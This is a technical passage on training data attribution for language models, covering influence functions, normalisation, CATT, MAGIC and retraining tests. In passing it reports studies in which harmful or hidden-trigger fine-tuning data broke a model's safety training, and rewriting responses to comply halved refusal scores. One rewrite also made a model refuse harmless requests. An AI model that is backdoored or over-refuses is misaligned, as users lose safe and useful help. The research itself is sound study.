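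Yu, Ghosal and Gan (*Correcting Influence*, 2026) object that tokens in a text are highly correlated, so one token's score also contains the effects of its context. They instead compute influence on the features of a sparse autoencoder and map the results back to tokens. The sum above holds whether or not the tokens are independent, but their objection applies to treating one token's score as its separate contribution, which is how most people would read a highlighted text.

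### Documents that top every list

Influence is a dot product, so it equals the length of the query gradient times the length of the parameter response times the cosine of the angle between them. If the query gradient has length 1, a document with a response of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 has an influence of 2, while a document with a response of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has an influence of 0.9. Because its response is so long, the first document can outrank more relevant ones for many unrelated queries.

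Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images were selected, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.168, so many of them were outliers or mistakes. The pattern was the same in a model that classified surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the top training examples were all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi".

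These outliers did affect the loss on the test images. When Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images and retrained, the test loss changed by 0.0106 on average. Their own method picks more typical images, and removing those changed the loss by about 0.0085. The difference between the two results is within the margin of error. But removing the outliers moved the parameters about ten times as far, so they had large effects on the model as a whole as well as on the test image.

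### Limiting the overall change

RelatIF asks which example can change the observable most if the model as a whole may change only by a fixed amount. Let $r=-H^{-1}g$ be an example's parameter response. A change of weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $\epsilon r$ and the observable by $\epsilon\,\mathcal I_f$. If the parameters may move no further than $\delta$, the largest permitted $\epsilon$ is $\delta/\|r\|$, so we should rank examples by

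$$\frac{|\mathcal I_f(z)|}{\|r\|}.$$

An alternative is to limit the expected squared change in the loss, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The divisor is then $\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}$, the square root of the magnitude of the example's self-influence. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy. With this divisor, the 10,000 digit queries returned 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.938. For "Vasyukov", RelatIF returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsarakov".

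The drawback is easiest to see in the four-point regression. A point's training gradient is its residual times $-(1,t)$, so dividing by the length of the response cancels the size of the residual. For the prediction at $t=0$, both middle points get a score of size 0.93 and both end points get 0.64. But when we remove the points one at a time, the prediction changes by 0.286 and 0.071 for the middle points, and by 0.5 and 0.333 for the end points. The normalised score no longer predicts the size of the change. We also can't add up the scores to estimate the effect of removing several examples, unless we keep the lengths and multiply them back in.

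### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search a whole pretraining corpus. It turns each gradient into

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

and scores a document by the cosine between its $G$ and the query's. $V$ is the optimizer's estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter, $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ is a curvature matrix built from the projected gradients. The squared length of $R^{-1/2}\phi$ is $\phi^\top R^{-1}\phi$, so taking the cosine amounts to RelatIF's limit on changes in loss. TrackStar also mixes gradients from the queries into $R$. This reduces the weight of directions that all the questions share, such as those for the wording "is located in the following country".

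Chang and colleagues tested the parts of this formula on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the same 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as in their comparison of output functions. The retrieval score is again the average of one over the rank of the first correct sentence. The last column shows how much the answer's probability rises after one training step on a retrieved sentence.

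| Ranking method | Retrieval score | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Cosine | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Cosine with $R$ from training data | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Cosine with $V$ and the same $R$ | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar, with the mixed $R$ | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | n/a | 0.52% |

Normalisation mattered even more on C4, whose 365 million passages are up to 2,048 tokens long. Without it, the retrieval score was 0.003, and long, irrelevant passages often ranked first. Using cosine similarity raised the score to 0.252, and the increase in probability was 1.95% instead of 0.04%.

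That last result is surprising because normalisation should help us find documents with a large effect relative to their overall effect, and a single training step doesn't limit the overall effect. On the digits, the typical images had no larger an effect than the outliers, but here the normalised scores found passages with much larger effects. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in noise, which would mean that many of the large dot products were errors.

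Some noise remained. When asked for the language of "Présent", the model wrongly answered English, and the third-ranked passage for that query repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" with lists of languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score when a passage repeats them.

### How normalisation favours short texts

Suppose a document has $n$ tokens whose gradients are orthogonal and have norm 1, and one of them points in the same direction as the query gradient, which also has norm 1. The dot product of the query gradient with the summed token gradients is 1, regardless of $n$. The cosine is $1/\sqrt n$, because the other tokens increase the norm of the sum without adding to the dot product. If we average the token gradients instead of summing them, the dot product is $1/n$.

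| Tokens | Sum | Cosine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.083 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.004 |

The cosine therefore favours the short text by a factor of 4.5, and the mean favours it by a factor of 20. Replacing dot products with cosines made LESS choose longer examples because its dot products had used means, which favour short texts more than cosines do. When the dot products use sums, as in TrackStar, switching to cosines shifts the ranking towards shorter texts. If training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, as is common, a document's weight grows with its length, so the sum is the score that matches the derivative.

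### Rescaling each token

Normalising a whole document's gradient leaves the balance between its tokens unchanged, so a few tokens with large gradients can still determine its direction. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) rescale each token's gradient to length one, add up the results, and then rescale the sum. They leave out the curvature matrix.

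They fine-tuned language models on invented biographies and asked for people's dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. When a model answered correctly, they checked whether that person's biography ranked first. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, it ranked first in 5.6% of cases with dot products, 12.2% with cosines and 21.9% with RelatIF. Rescaling each token raised this to 94.1%, and rescaling the sum as well raised it to 95.6%. Retraining without individual biographies confirmed that, for the correct answers, the person's own biography had the largest effect.

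On a harder dataset, a model had to work out a birthday from the name of a festival. The method found the expected text in 50% of cases, compared with 17% for RelatIF. But retraining confirmed the expected text's influence for only 13% of correct answers, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either method measures influence.

Liu and Yang argue that influence functions overestimate the effect of tokens with large gradients. In a logistic regression, they found that the error in the predicted parameters grew linearly with the length of the gradient. This is weak evidence, because the predicted effect also grows linearly, so a constant percentage error would produce the same pattern. In the four-point regression, the error also grows with the residual, but there the formula underestimates the effect of removal. Liu and Yang's better evidence is that a language model's parameters barely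 changed when they retrained it without some of the top-ranked training texts.

Token rescaling also cancels the factor $1-p$ in each token's cross-entropy gradient, which gives confidently predicted tokens much more weight. Liu and Yang don't discuss this side effect.

### The CATT study

Yu and colleagues removed that factor on purpose. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from known documents. In one task, a new function token returns the same new answer token for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in formats such as tutorials and test suites. None of these documents contains the query's wording, "The output of f(67) is".

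A harder version adds an equal number of distractors, which are single lines in exactly the query's wording, with the same answer but a different function. Another task teaches rules for sending objects to a "Cedar" or "Birch" queue based on one property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap. The main experiments used 50 facts with up to 50 documents each, and three training runs for most methods. The models learned most of the facts, and reached 100% accuracy on the functions once each function had at least five documents.

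If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the fraction of them ranked in the top $N$. On the functions without distractors, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but part of the fall may come from having fewer passes over each document. They kept the training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw a lone document 200 times but each of fifty documents four times.

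For the training gradient, they then replaced cross-entropy with negative log-odds for every token and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. "Dot product" means the method uses no curvature matrix.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy: mean | Sum | Top 10 | Log-odds: mean | Sum | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
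| Functions, dot product | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Queues, dot product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Queues, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

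Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 (the dot product). On the functions, the answer tokens were among the ten highest scores 5 to 11 times as often as chance with log-odds, but near or below chance with cross-entropy. For one document about queues, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to item names and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the queue names and ranked it 12th.

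Yu and colleagues describe the original problem as dilution, in which irrelevant tokens drown out the few that matter. With the distractors, though, much of the problem came from dividing by length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document about a function has about 240, so taking the mean strongly favors the distractor. Using the sum with log-odds raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.18 to 0.99 without discarding any tokens.

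TrackStar's recall stayed low on this task, at 0.18 with the log-odds mean and 0.13 with the top ten tokens. It still divides by the norm of the whole document's gradient, which probably favours the short distractors, though Yu and colleagues did not check this.

The benchmark is easy in that BM25 had a recall of at least 0.96 on all three tasks, because the queries share rare words with the correct documents. All the answers are single tokens. The best number of tokens to keep was higher for the queues than for the functions, and outside a benchmark there is no list of correct documents to help choose it.

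### Removing the documents and retraining

A method with high recall finds the documents that state a fact, but the model may depend on other documents. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a set of facts from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small (300 million parameters) on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the original model again with eight random seeds. Without removal, retrained models got about 86% of the 50 facts right. The table shows the drop in accuracy for each method, in percentage points.

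| Method | Standard version | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | n/a |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the log-odds. Removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25's selection contained 76% of those examples, and removing that selection lowered accuracy by 15 points. The results on Wikipedia were similar, where a training step on the passages TrackStar selected raised the answer's probability more than a step on sentences that state the fact.

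Some of the larger drop was not specific to the target fact. For EK-FAC, removing the examples selected with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, by 14 to 15 points, compared with 11 for the standard selection. For TRAK, the drop was 12 points, compared with 4. Some of the top-ranked examples teach the model what answers to a type of question look like. To separate these effects, we could rank examples by a contrast between two facts with the same relation, which should cancel much of what the facts share.

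### Why might the wrong derivative work better?

The models in these experiments were trained on cross-entropy, so the factor $1-p$ belongs in the derivative. A score without it doesn't estimate the effect of changing a document's weight. Several things could explain why leaving it out helps.

The experiments remove whole sets of documents, while the derivative describes a tiny change. Suppose a training text pushes up the log-odds $s$ of its answer with a force of $1-p$, and the rest of the data pulls $s$ back towards zero with a force of $0.01s$. The forces balance at $s=3.36$, where $p=0.966$. The influence formula predicts that removing the text lowers $s$ by

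$$\frac{1-p}{0.01+p(1-p)}=0.79.$$

In fact $s$ falls to zero, a drop of 3.36. The text's gradient is small only because the model already fits the text, and it would grow if $s$ began to fall. Replacing $1-p$ with 1 in the numerator predicts a drop of 23.6, which is far too large, but it moves confidently learned texts up the ranking. We could test this explanation by reducing the weight of a fact's documents by 1% in one run and by 100% in another, with the same random seed. Cross-entropy should rank documents better for the small change, and log-odds for the large one.

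A poor curvature matrix could also be responsible. In a direction that only tokens with probability $p$ constrain, the push is proportional to $1-p$ and the curvature to $p(1-p)$, so dividing the push by the curvature cancels the factor $1-p$ and leaves $1/p$. This is 1.01 for $p=0.99$ and 2 for $p=0.5$. With damping of 0.1, these become 0.09 and 1.43, so the confident token again loses most of its weight. A plain dot product keeps the whole factor $1-p$. If this explanation is right, log-odds partly make up for missing curvature, which fits EK-FAC having much higher recall than the dot product under cross-entropy. But EK-FAC also improved with log-odds, even though Yu and colleagues used almost no damping in CATT. Repeating the test on a model small enough to compute the exact Gauss-Newton matrix would show whether the advantage of log-odds disappears when the curvature is exact.

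The problem may instead be timing. A model can learn a fact from a document early in training, when $p$ is low, and the document's gradient can be almost zero by the end. If so, methods that follow the training run should do well with cross-entropy, but TracIn's recall was only 0.21 on the functions and 0.05 with distractors. TracIn used eight evenly spaced checkpoints, and the first one on the functions came after about 125 steps. The loss had fallen quickly, so the checkpoints may have missed most of the learning. Saving more checkpoints early in training would help show whether timing is the problem.

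The result may also not carry over to pretraining. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK, which failed on the full set of Wikipedia sentences, used log-odds gradients. It corrected each text by its average $1-p$, which only ranged from 0.6 to 1, so the method was close to the log-odds version that worked well in CATT. Applying $1-p$ to each token instead, which restores the cross-entropy gradient, raised the retrieval score from 0.001 to 0.122.

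The difference may depend on which tokens the model predicts confidently. In CATT, repeated fine-tuning had probably pushed the probabilities of the answers close to 1. In ordinary text, many of the most predictable tokens belong to grammar or fixed phrases, and log-odds give them full weight too. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues left the markers around each answer out of the loss because the model predicted them almost perfectly. A version of CATT could test this explanation by mixing the invented facts into a large body of ordinary text and varying the number of passes while keeping the number of documents fixed. If the explanation is right, log-odds should help less, or even hurt, when the model has seen each fact only once or twice.

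## Testing predicted changes against retraining

An influence score predicts the outcome of a training run that nobody has done, so we have to do that run, or something close to it, to check the score. Researchers use four main tests, which differ mostly in how much training they need.

The cheapest is a single training step on one document, with the observable measured before and after. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and training gradient $g$,

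$$f(\theta-\eta g)-f(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f^\top g.$$

The inverse Hessian doesn't appear here, so the step tests the two gradients and their signs but not the parameter response. The error of this approximation is proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate should cut it to about a quarter. If it doesn't, one of the gradients is probably wrong. We can check the solver without any training by multiplying the solved query vector by $G+\lambda I$ and seeing whether the result matches the query gradient.

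The next test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of retraining after removing the same number at random. This takes a few runs per method. It shows whether the top-ranked examples include data the model depends on, but not whether their order or the sizes of the predicted changes are right.

Leave-one-out retraining takes one run for each example we want to test, and lets us compare each predicted effect with a measured one. It most closely matches the classical formula with $\epsilon=-1/N$. Many studies save compute by continuing from the trained parameters for a few per cent of the original training, which leaves the warm-start gap between continued training and retraining from scratch.

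The test that needs the most compute trains perhaps a hundred models, each on a random subset of the data. For each subset, we add up the scores of its examples and compare the total with the retrained model's loss or logit on the query. The same models can be used to test the scores for every query and every training example. Because the subsets are random, the test shows whether the scores predict the effects of data changes that weren't chosen using the scores.

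### A linear datamodeling score from five subsets

Suppose a model is trained on six examples and gives a completion a log-probability of -2.0. Dividing each example's influence by $N$ gives its predicted contribution: 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C, -0.1 for D, -0.2 for E and -0.3 for F. To predict the log-probability after training on a subset, we start from -2.0 and subtract the contributions of the missing examples. If we keep only A, B and D, the contributions of C, E and F sum to $0.1-0.2-0.3=-0.4$, so the prediction is -1.6.

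| Examples kept | Predicted | Measured after retraining | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | -1.6 | -1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, E | -1.8 | -1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, F | -2.0 | -1.7 | 3 | 2 |
| A, E, F | -2.2 | -2.6 | 4 | 5 |
| D, E, F | -2.6 | -2.4 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one. With $n$ subsets and rank differences $d_k$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8.$$

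That is the linear datamodeling score for this query. Researchers usually report an average over many queries. Five subsets are far too few in practice, because a random ordering would score 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

The score doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. If we multiplied all six contributions by ten, the first prediction would be a log-probability of +2.0, which is impossible, but the score would still be 0.8. A plot of predicted against measured values would show the error.

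### Noise between training runs

Two runs on the same data usually give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn differed greatly across random seeds. In one comparison, an example got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came late.

The measured effects are noisy too. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

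$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The averages are over training runs on the same data. A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from randomness in training that no function of the data can predict.

For a single document, this noise can be much larger than the effect. In the example from the first section, an extra copy raised a log-probability by 0.002. If the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and we train $n$ models with the copy and $n$ without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.05\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing that to 0.001, half the effect, would take 5,000 models on each side.

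Noise also limits how high the linear datamodeling score can be. If the choice of subset and the random seed contribute equal variance to the observable, even a perfect prediction of each subset's average over seeds correlates at only $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, with the results of single runs. Averaging four runs per subset raises this maximum to 0.89.

When the noise between retraining runs is larger than one example's effect, we should predict the average result over runs and average the scores across models as well. Park and colleagues found that averaging the scores improved TRAK significantly. TRAK trains each model on a different random subset of the data, so the average estimates the effect of leaving an example out across many possible training sets.

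Averaging over training runs can hide a training example's effect. Adding the example might change the probability a model gives an answer from 0.5 in every run to 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the others, leaving the average unchanged. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data. They also show that influence functions emerge from this framework as a limit of following the training run, without assuming a convex loss.

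The other option is to fix all the randomness and study one particular model, which suits someone who wants to know why a deployed model behaves as it does. The variance term is then zero, so a perfect prediction is possible.

### Measured accuracy

Ilyas and Engstrom took this second option. With the seed fixed, they removed different random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with those MAGIC predicted from its exact derivative. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the sizes of the changes in loss nearly right, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to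 rescale them to fit on the same plot.

The scores fell as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the observable doesn't change linearly as the weights move far from their current values. The curvature matrix can't be the cause, since the derivative is exact.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Because the seed is fixed, part of what MAGIC predicts is specific to one run, such as the effect of an example's place in the data order. A method that perfectly predicted the average over seeds could still do badly on this test. But the size of the gap and the failure on Gemma are strong evidence that EK-FAC does not explain an individual fine-tuned model well.

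MAGIC is accurate, but each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one GPU, less than TRAK or EK-FAC took for a single query, but the method is infeasible for a large pretraining run. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights on examples, and many standard training procedures don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, although the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

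Kreer and colleagues compared their Bayesian influence functions with EK-FAC on an image model with 2 million parameters, retraining it on 100 random subsets of its training data and repeating the experiment with five seeds. The two methods scored about equally, though EK-FAC did slightly better on larger sets of images and the Bayesian method slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient dot products, but TRAK ran on only one model, without the averaging across models that normally helps it.

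The methods mostly agreed with each other within a seed, but the scores varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effects of individual examples. The design may have added to the problem, because they trained the model that supplied the scores for eight epochs but the retrained models for only one.

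On text, the Bayesian method did worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, its best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and the plain dot product scored 0.198. Kreer and colleagues attribute the Bayesian method's lower score to the sampler and expect better samplers to close the gap. EK-FAC's lead over the dot product is small given the extra work of estimating curvature.

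We can't compare these numbers with MAGIC's, because Kreer and colleagues' formula computes the correlation across queries within each subset, while MAGIC computes it across subsets for each query. When the correlation is computed across queries, a query that is hard for every model affects it, even if no change to the data would make that query easier.

In their May 2026 study of trajectory-based attribution, Deng and colleagues used a narrower form of leave-one-out. They dropped an example from a single update, replayed the rest of the training run unchanged, and measured the loss on a validation example. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in that loss for models trained with AdamW. One column uses the older formula, which assumes plain gradient descent, and the other uses their version, which models AdamW's updates.

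| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

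Modelling the right optimizer improved predictions in every row, and so did a lower learning rate. Each update adds a small linearisation error, and larger updates add more. These errors accumulate until training ends, so predictions are better for examples seen near the end. Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the error left after modelling AdamW was in the predicted parameters, not in the step from parameters to loss. They also derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true size of the error was 0.83 to 0.89, so we may be able to tell in advance which scores to distrust.

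### The early evidence from image models

Doubts about influence functions in deep learning go back to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). The paper first tested a tiny network for classifying irises, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Using an approximate solver instead of the exact Hessian made only a marginal difference, so better solvers would not have fixed these failures.

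On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50. Results also varied widely between test images. For each test image, Basu and colleagues computed the correlation over only the 40 training images with the highest scores. This test is demanding because small errors can reorder examples with similar scores. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was higher for ResNet-50, at 0.36, and was 0.63 for another deep network, VGG13.

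On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations between predicted and measured changes were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the measurements as well as the predictions. They had measured the effect of removing an image by training the finished model for two more epochs without it. But training for two more epochs with every image present also lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, and the effect of removing a single image would be too small to detect next to a change that large.

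The obvious fix is a control run that continues training for just as long on all the data. A control of this kind later raised Bae and colleagues' correlation on clothing images. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedures may have caused the fragility. These replies explain much of the failure as a mismatch between the prediction and the measurement, but they don't make the formula reliable for questions about training from scratch.

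### Relevant text and influential text

Checking whether the top documents look right can't replace retraining, because a document's subject doesn't show whether it changed the model. The model may have already learned a fact in the document from a hundred others, and a text on another subject can teach it the form of the answer. On FTRACE-TREX, removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts reduced accuracy far less than removing the larger selection that EK-FAC ranked highest.

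In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how far the two kinds of ranking differ. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and ranked 1,000 documents per dataset with 12 methods, which used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores was negligible, so one can't substitute for the other. They did no retraining, so we can't tell from the study which ranking is closer to the truth.

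This matters for the best-known negative result on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on data with labelled categories. A method succeeded if it ranked training examples from the query's category highest. They tested a plain gradient dot product and two approximations of the inverse Hessian, LiSSA and DataInf, against representation similarity, which compares the model's internal states for the query and the training example. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B, in per cent.

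| Task | Three gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half the data | 92.5 to 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 to 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion, out of five | 26.7 to 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same kind of arithmetic, out of ten | 98.0 to 99.0 | 100 |
| Same hidden trigger, one trigger | 72.0 to 73.0 | 100 |
| Same hidden trigger, five triggers | 26.0 to 42.6 | 100 |

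Most of these tests reward finding similar text, which is what representation similarity does. That doesn't easily explain why the gradient methods hardly ever ranked the harmful examples first. As a group, these examples clearly caused the behaviour, since harmful prompts succeeded against the model 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on benign data alone and 90.48% of the time after fine-tuning on the mixture. Any single harmful example might have made little difference while the other 19 remained. This could explain low scores for harmful examples, but not why a benign example about recycling paper ranked first for a question about insider trading.

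The first of three causes that Li and colleagues propose is approximation error. If the Hessian has few directions with any curvature, then $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the method reduces to a dot product. That fits their finding that the gradient methods often performed alike. But this holds only if the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$ in the directions where the gradients lie. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, every training gradient lies in directions with some curvature, because the matrix is computed from the same examples. If the curvature there is 1 and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.1, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 0.91, while $I/\lambda$ multiplies it by 10. A better solver or less damping could therefore matter, and they did not try EK-FAC.

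The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence, since accuracy was unstable from one checkpoint to the next. The proximal Bregman response shows that the damped formula doesn't require the model to be at a minimum, so non-convergence alone doesn't invalidate it. The instability is still a practical problem for anyone with only one checkpoint.

The third cause, which they call the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. This objection leaves out the query gradient, which gives two equally long movements very different influences if only one affects the observable. The objection would be fair against a method that ranked examples by how far they moved the parameters.

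Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on small subsets that each method selected. On the emotion and grammar data, the subsets chosen by representation similarity gave better models. This experiment involves training, but it tests which examples make a good small training set, and an example can be useful in a small set without having had much effect in the full one.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

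In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tried to trace a model's tendency to say that it can't answer an unanswerable question. They measured this tendency as the average log-probability of such replies to 300 held-out questions. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking. Then they retrained each model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses, keeping the selection, starting point and data order the same.

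The formula directly predicts the effects of deleting and doubling examples, but neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable, sometimes went the wrong way, and did not grow steadily when Luo and colleagues varied the weight. Rewriting the responses worked well. The model declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when they gave an answer. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

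They repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives one model's scores on HarmBench, a test where a higher score means a safer model. Without intervention, the score was 0.841. "Helpful" examples are those that EK-FAC predicted would increase refusals, and "harmful" examples are those that it predicted would reduce them.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
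|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it. Both changes were the opposite of what was predicted, though they were small enough that they could be noise. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply cut the score by half. Rewriting them to refuse had little effect on this test but a larger one on others, and it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

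Luo and colleagues are careful to say that rewriting doesn't test the influence prediction. If $z'$ is the example with its new response, the formula predicts a change of

$$\frac{\mathcal I_f(z')-\mathcal I_f(z)}{N}$$

from the swap, compared with $-\mathcal I_f(z)/N$ from deletion. A response that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so deleting it does little. A new response that contradicts what the model has learned can have a large gradient. Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the rewritten refusals to answer, and the examples that had been harmful switched to helpful. The ranking was therefore useful for finding the right questions to rewrite, even though it failed to predict the effects of the original answers.

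The predicted and measured quantities differ somewhat here too. EK-FAC scored the log-probability of particular replies, but Luo and colleagues measured how often the model declined to answer. A stricter test would also report the log-probability of those replies after retraining.

Other attempts to delete a behaviour have had similar trouble. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried many attribution methods and reported that removing targeted examples from the fine-tuning data of OLMo models often had very little effect on broad habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. One commenter on the post called the title mildly misleading, and another reported a quick replication in which removing the bold formatting from the right data did help. The second commenter got a different starting rate of bold text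 and warned that the replication might be off in subtle ways, so the dispute is unresolved.

### Why adding up scores can misjudge a group

Deletion experiments remove many examples at once, while the formula scores each example as if all the others were still there. Suppose that fifty documents state a fact and any five would be enough to teach it. Removing one document changes almost nothing, so each score is near zero and so is their sum, even though the model would not learn the fact if all fifty were removed. A habit that appears in most of a fine-tuning dataset could persist after filtering for the same reason.

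Sums of the predicted effects of individual examples often work better than this, as they did when Koh and colleagues used them to rank groups in logistic regression experiments. But their theoretical analysis shows that predicted and actual group effects correlate strongly only under certain conditions, so we can't assume they will on new data.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term of the expansion. Let the group make up a fraction $p$ of the data, let $H_U$ be the average Hessian of its members' losses, and let $\Delta$ be the parameter change we get by adding up the individual predictions. When we remove the group, their estimate becomes

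$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{1-p}\Big[I-\frac{p}{1-p}\big(I-H^{-1}H_U\big)\Big]\Delta.$$

If the group has the same average curvature as the whole dataset, then $H_U=H$ and the estimate is $\Delta/(1-p)$. Removing half the data doubles the prediction, because the remaining half supplies only half the total curvature. If the curvatures differ, the term in brackets adjusts for how removing some members changes the effect of removing the others.

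We can try this on the four-point regression, where removing the second and fourth points lowered the prediction at $t=1$ by 0.4. The individual parameter changes add up to $(0.1,-0.2)$, which predicts a fall of only 0.10. The group's average Hessian and the matrix we need from it are

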